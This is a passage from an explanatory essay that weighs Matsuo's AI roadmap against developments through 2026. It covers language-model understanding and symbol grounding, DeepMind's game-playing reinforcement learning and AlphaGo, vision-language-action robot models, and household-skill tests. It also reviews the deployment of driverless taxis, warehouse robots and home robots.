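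Mathematics suits a machine without a body unusually well. Its objects are abstract, and a computer can check the answers, which helps in both training and testing. Software has some of the same advantages. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in March 2025 that the best models could complete software tasks that take a skilled person about an hour. That length had been doubling about every seven months, and it has grown rapidly since. Because the models succeed at tasks of that length only half the time, the measurements do not show that AI can do an office job unsupervised.

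Office use began earlier and with simpler work. In 2023 Matsuo listed companies that had introduced language models that April. Staff at the education company Benesse used them to summarise minutes, draft emails and look for loopholes in contracts. Panasonic Connect's staff used them for programming, translation and technical questions, such as which plastics resist both chemicals and fire. The city of Yokosuka was testing a model for drafting documents about fire equipment inspections. Much of this is the secretarial work that Matsuo had placed at the end of the chart.

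By April 2025 he expected AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps by themselves, to take on more of the job. They would compile lists of sales prospects, write to them, arrange meetings and take the minutes. Support for office workers arrived about seven years early, but education, the other main application of this stage, has moved more slowly. Kurohashi said that AI could teach mathematics and English as well as a teacher, but that schools made limited use of it, perhaps because people were uncomfortable with the idea.

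### Matsuo's later accounts

Matsuo kept the order of the stages as language processing improved. *Special Features of Deep Learning and Symbol Emergence* (Matsuo, 2020), an editorial for a journal issue on symbols and deep learning, set out two hurdles. Researchers first had to build a world model from both sensor and motor data, and then connect its concepts with words. This is essentially the sequence from stage two to stage five.

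He was blunter that December in *相対化する知性* (Intelligence Made Relative, 2020), a talk at the economics institute where he had spoken in 2015. He called current language processing "not the real thing". A model processing the sentence "There is a big apple tree" had learned that "apple" often appears near "fruit", but not what an apple or a tree was. He said the same of GPT-3. He compared the mind to a computer with an "animal operating system", which perceives and moves, and a "language app" running on top. Neural translation, he said, used only the app. He found it remarkable that this could match people at all, and expected a system with both to surpass them completely.

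The abstract of Matsuo (2021), in *Deep learning and artificial intelligence*, names embodiment and symbol grounding as the two essential problems left by models such as GPT-3. Yet in his slides from the same year, he suggested that GPT-3 might make legal work, personnel management, procurement and negotiation possible. By then he seems to have separated what language models could do from whether they understood. In 2022, Matsuo Lab slides still listed conversations that involve carrying out work as something AI was bad at, because such conversations contain tasks within tasks.

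Matsuo's tone changed after the release of ChatGPT. In February 2023 he told an audience that ChatGPT had a more advanced understanding of meaning than earlier models. He said that a model that predicts mathematical texts learns to manipulate mathematical concepts, and that one that predicts dialogue in novels learns something like a theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people think. He added that researchers were surprised by how much GPT-3 had learned, and he expected almost all white-collar work to be affected. That December he wrote that much of human language processing, and even creativity, could be modelled. He did not mention the roadmap on either occasion or say that its order had been wrong.

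In his March 2025 talk on the future of engineers, Matsuo suggested that AI's success raised the question of what it means for a person to understand something. The following month he named agents for desk work and robots for physical work as the two areas where AI's uses would grow next. He presented them side by side, with neither depending on the other.

### Whether language models understand

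The argument that language models lack understanding is close to what Matsuo said in 2020. Harnad, who named the symbol grounding problem, posted *Afterthoughts on grounding prompted by DeepSeek* on his blog, which includes the DeepSeek model's summary of one of his papers. According to the summary, language models only manipulate symbols by statistical patterns and lack genuine understanding because they have no experience of sensing and moving. On this view, a model might write well about apples while connecting the word "apple" only to other words, not to the fruit.

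In *ChatGPT 等语言大模型到底做对了什么？* (What Did ChatGPT and Other Large Language Models Get Right?), the linguist Yuan Yulin (袁, 2025) compares language models to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of things. He prefers this to the common comparison with the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, where a person who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following rules. Text contains many descriptions of how people use tables and what they do when they are hungry. A language model can use these descriptions to build an approximate model of the world, even though it has never used a table or felt hungry.

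Taniguchi offers a reason why this might work. He has proposed that a society collectively develops a language that captures what its members have sensed and done. In 2024 slides for MEXT, a Japanese ministry, he suggested that language models may understand the world "as if they had a body". The bodily experience would be that of the people who wrote the text. Koji Kawahara, a generative linguist, goes further in *言語学からみた記号接地，問題？* (Symbol Grounding from the Viewpoint of Linguistics: A Problem?), arguing that grounding is not a problem for language models and not a very important one for how people acquire language.

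The models' performance is strong evidence against the claim that they have only surface associations, since these would hardly be enough to pass an unseen examination. It cannot refute Harnad, who accepts that the models perform well but objects that their words are not connected to the things they refer to. Training on images answers part of this objection, because a model such as CLIP connects the word "apple" to pictures of apples, but this training doesn't involve picking up or tasting one.

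If Harnad is right, stage five has not really happened, and Matsuo's strict claim that understanding requires perception and action could still be true. But the claim would predict much less than it appeared to in 2015, because machines can translate, pass examinations and do office work without that kind of understanding. If Yuan and Taniguchi are right, perception and action did have to come before language, but people had already done both and written down what they learned. The use of images in training supports the roadmap's placing of seeing before language, but not its placing of robots between them.

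In a survey for the 2024 fiscal year, the Japan Science and Technology Agency described a similar pattern, in which deep learning first proved useful for perception and then spread to both language and movement. Recognition came first, as Matsuo had predicted, but language did not come after movement as he had expected.

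## Robots and learning by trial since 2015: what happened to stages three and four

When Matsuo's book came out, a program that played video games made advances in robotics and interaction seem near. In 2013 researchers at DeepMind, a London company that Google bought soon afterwards, gave the program only the screen image and the score of old Atari games. It was bad at first at Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. It later found that opening a passage at one side of the wall let the ball bounce around behind the bricks and score many points. The same program could also learn Space Invaders. In his November 2016 lecture, Matsuo said that it beat the human high score in more than 30 of about 60 games, the ones that depend on reflexes. The others, such as puzzles and adventures, need memory and thought.

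The program combined deep learning with reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error from rewards. Reinforcement learning was an old method, but programmers had always had to define the features of each situation, such as the coordinates of the ball and the paddle. DeepMind left this to a neural network. For a screen *s* and a possible move *a*, the network estimates Q(*s*, *a*), the total score to expect after making that move and playing well from then on. After each move, the computer compares this estimate with

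r + γ max Q(*s′*, *a′*),

where r is the points just scored, *s′* is the new screen and "max" selects the best next move *a′*. The number γ is slightly below 1, so that later points count for a little less. Training adjusts the network to bring the two values closer together. Chipping at the side of the wall earns little at the time, but it gains value because it leads to screens from which the program can score heavily.

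Researchers soon tried similar methods on machines, and Matsuo's slides from early 2016 list three examples from the previous year. In May 2015, a robot at the University of California, Berkeley, learned to fit parts onto a toy plane. It watched through a camera, tried the part in roughly the right place and pushed when the part seemed to fit. The same month, the Tokyo company Preferred Networks had toy cars that taught themselves to drive. In December, Preferred Networks and the robot maker Fanuc had a robot that got better with practice at picking up objects.

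In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players by four games to one, about nine years earlier than expected. The program treated the board as an image and used a network to judge who was ahead. It combined these judgements with a search through possible moves, and improved by playing about 30 million games against itself.

By May 2017 Matsuo thought his chart was almost entirely right, except that research was moving faster than it showed. Later that year, in his talk for JR East, he said that Moravec's paradox was being overturned and that engineers could already build a robot to tidy a house if they worked hard at it. In 2025 the paradox still held for robots. Michael Posa, a roboticist at the University of Pennsylvania, wrote that year in *Physical Learning for Robotics* that robots could not match a toddler's dexterity and that the gap between robots and AI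 without a body was widening.

### Why success in games did not carry over

Practice is much easier in a game than on a real robot. A robot arm that tried one grasp every ten seconds without stopping would need nine and a half years to make 30 million attempts. In 2016 Google had 14 arms practise at the same time and share their experience, which would cut the time to about eight months. But real arms also wear out and drop things, and someone has to put the objects back.

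A robot can practise in a simulator instead, but simulators miss some of the difficulties of handling objects. *X2Real* (2026), a set of simulated tests for robots, lists sensor noise, the physics of contact and control delays among the factors that tests on real robots automatically include. A robot that has learned to lift a simulated cup may drop a real one because the real cup slips differently.

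Robots could not learn movement from the internet the way language models had learned language. Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco company that develops AI models for robots, explained why in *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025). Nobody posts instructions for moving your arm to clean a greasy pan, because everyone knows how to do it and no one can easily put it into words. Video shows the movement but not the force. Touch sensors could record some of the force, but they are expensive, delicate and much less developed than cameras.

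Machines in the physical world also need to be far more reliable than game-playing programs, which can start another game after a loss. A mistake by a self-driving car may kill someone. Even if each step of a job succeeds 99 per cent of the time, a 50-step job succeeds only about 60 per cent of the time.

In 2022 slides, Matsuo Lab also used driving as an example of the tasks within tasks that AI was bad at. The lab described AI in the same slides as very powerful when it had one uniform task and plenty of data, which fits Go. A driver turning across traffic has to watch for pedestrians while judging the speed of oncoming cars and deciding whether to wait.

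### How current robot models work

Engineers build most current robot models by adapting a vision-language model, a network already trained on large amounts of text and images, so that it also produces movements. The result is called a vision-language-action model.

Engineers teach a model to move a robot using demonstrations. A person steers a robot by remote control, often by moving a matching pair of arms, and repeats a short activity hundreds of times while a computer records the camera images and the robot's movements. The engineers first train the model on recordings of many activities, which gives it general physical skills. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes a model trained on more than 100,000 hours of real-world movement, or over eleven years of continuous recording. The engineers then fine-tune the model by training it a little further on demonstrations of the particular job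 they want done.

*How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (2026) sets out what happens when the robot is working. At time *t* the model receives an observation *oₜ*, made up of camera images, an instruction in words, and the positions of the robot's joints and hand. From this it estimates

p(*aₜ*, *aₜ₊₁*, …, *aₜ₊ₘ* | *oₜ*),

the probability of each possible series of actions over the next few moments. The robot's motors carry out a likely series, the cameras take new images, and the model predicts again.

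These robots learn mostly by copying people, and trial and error plays a much smaller part than it did in Matsuo's roadmap. In November 2025 Physical Intelligence used reinforcement learning to make one of its models faster and more reliable, but that model had already learned from demonstrations.

Physical Intelligence's π0.7, from April 2026, is closer to the planning that Matsuo expected in the robotics stage. According to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, a second, smaller model produces pictures of the intended result of each intermediate step. With π0.7, a two-armed industrial robot successfully folded T-shirts 80 per cent of the time, although nobody had recorded any folding on that type of robot.

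### Two tests of household skill

In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published fifteen robot challenges that people find easy, such as using a key, turning a sock inside out and making a peanut butter sandwich. Physical Intelligence fine-tuned its latest model on them, with under nine hours of data for most tasks. On average the robots succeeded 52 per cent of the time and got 72 per cent of the way through a task. An ordinary vision-language model given the same fine-tuning, but with no earlier training on robot data, never completed a task and got 9 per cent of the way through on average.

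The other test was in 30 homes that were new to the robots. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, reported results from Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots. Its robots tried to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds, and an attempt counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole job. They succeeded in 56 per cent of attempts, compared with 9 per cent for a version trained without Figure's data on human behaviour.

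Some laboratory scores are higher, but Figure's test in whole homes is the better guide to housework. *WLA³* (2026) reports an average of 81.9 per cent on six tasks after researchers changed the position of objects, the lighting or the background. However, *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) notes that robot models usually cope better with new lighting and backgrounds than with a moved camera or a different starting position.

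Building robots on language models reverses part of the roadmap. Matsuo expected a machine to form concepts by seeing and acting, then learn words for them. These robots start with words and pictures. Holson explained the benefit in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*. Before anyone trains the robot to handle a teapot, its model already contains information about what a teapot is and that someone might want to fill it with water. But the ordinary vision-language model's failure shows that this information does not include the skill of lifting the pot. Robots did need experience of acting to learn to act, which is a weaker claim than Matsuo's that machines needed it to learn language.

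### Can robots learn dexterity without touch?

Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner and began building humanoid robots at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1992, thinks today's training methods will not produce dexterity. In his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he argued that companies were collecting the wrong data and trying to learn the wrong thing from it.

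Brooks noted that deep learning's successes in speech recognition, image labelling and language models all depend on engineers preparing the data in ways that suit human hearing, sight or language. Speech systems, for example, use methods that telephone engineers developed to keep the parts of a sound that a listener needs. Nobody has a comparable way to record, store and play back touch.

He then described how much people rely on touch. A hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure. In a film from a Swedish laboratory, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. When her fingertips are anaesthetised, she fumbles repeatedly and takes four times as long. Brooks concluded that video of people's hands leaves out too much of what a robot would have to learn. He also objected that robot models go straight from what the robot senses now to its next action,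 whereas people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it.

Brooks had cited Holson's challenges, so the results from Physical Intelligence are the best reply to him. Within about three months, its robots had completed 11 of the 15 challenges without force sensors. Holson, who works with Brooks, had thought the key and peanut butter tasks would require them. A camera on the robot's wrist shows the rubber on its fingers bending and the knife pressing into the bread, and the model can estimate the force from these images. Physical Intelligence interprets Moravec's paradox as a shortage of data, and holds that machines can learn physical skills once people have recorded enough examples.

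This is strong evidence that cameras can replace touch in more tasks than Brooks or Holson expected. Figure's results also suggest that data on human behaviour is more useful than Brooks thought, although folding towels and bedding takes little force and an error of a centimetre or two rarely matters. Neither result shows how a robot could handle objects it cannot see, such as keys in a pocket, and Holson said that nobody yet knows how to do this.

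Brooks's forecast is also about robots in use, not demonstrations, and he expects their dexterity to remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036. A robot that succeeds half the time does not refute this, and Holson warned that a different table, light or sock might make it fail. In *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, which set harder challenges such as separating an egg and putting on a duvet cover, Holson compared current robots to "a three year old with the patience of a computer".

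### What was in use by late 2026

Driverless taxis are the clearest success. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, served five major American cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026. Brooks wrote in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* and other posts from 2026 that Waymo now had a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco. Anyone there can book a ride, so the taxis are in ordinary use, though 4,000 is a tiny number compared with all the cars in the city.

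The cars still need human help. Remote staff can tell a car to ignore a dead traffic light, and gig workers earn about 20 dollars for jobs such as shutting a door that a passenger left open. During a power cut in December 2025, Waymo's cars got through more than 7,000 dark traffic signals, but they sent staff so many requests for confirmation that replies were delayed and waiting cars blocked junctions. Matsuo had doubted in 2016 that driverless cars could cope after an earthquake, and this much smaller emergency suggests he was right to worry. In May 2026, Waymo stopped driving on freeways after several safety incidents.

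Robots are common in warehouses, where suction cups and simple two-fingered grippers handle boxes and packages. Mobile robots from Brooks's current company work without remote operators in warehouses across North America. Robots that use the newer models are less independent. In February 2026, a Physical Intelligence partner that packs orders reported faster work and fewer failures, but it still had a team that stepped in remotely.

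Robot delivery to the door has hardly begun. Brooks knew of no plausible demonstration of a robot carrying a parcel from a van into a house. The food delivery robots on some streets need a person to load them, a customer to unload them and a remote operator who can take over.

There is less evidence on farm and construction machines. Matsuo Lab's 2022 slides include self-operating heavy machinery from the start-up DeepX as an example of learned movement, but this does not show how many builders use it. Driverless trucks have carried ore at some mines since 2008. They follow mapped routes on closed sites, so they are closer to what Matsuo called adult AI than to machines that adapt to whatever they encounter.

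Housework is further behind. The company Brooks co-founded has put 55 million cleaning robots in homes, but Matsuo did not count the Roomba as a solution, because someone has to tidy the floor before it can start. Humanoid robots in homes are at the trial stage. In January 2026 Brooks wrote that companies' plans for putting them in customers' homes all involved a remote operator. Robots have made even less progress in nursing care, and Brooks knew of none that could repeatedly help an old person get out of bed, wash or use the toilet.

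Companies and investors expect much more. The head of one humanoid company predicted that its robots would be in 10 per cent of American homes by 2030. Physical Intelligence was discussing a valuation of about 20 billion dollars in October 2026 (Dina, 2026, *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet*). The company's results impressed Holson enough that he cut his forecast for home robots from at least 15 years to at least six, but he pointed out that Waymo was driving on roads in 2009 and he could not buy a ride until 2024.

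The robotics stage therefore passes the test of ability, since machines can now plan their movements in changing surroundings. It passes the test of ordinary use for taxis and warehouse work but not for doorstep delivery, and there is too little evidence to pass it for farming. The interaction stage only partly passes the test of ability, because robots can adjust how hard they press in tasks that people have shown them but cannot yet do so reliably with unfamiliar objects. This stage fails the test of ordinary use because households and care homes cannot rely on robots for the work Matsuo had in mind.
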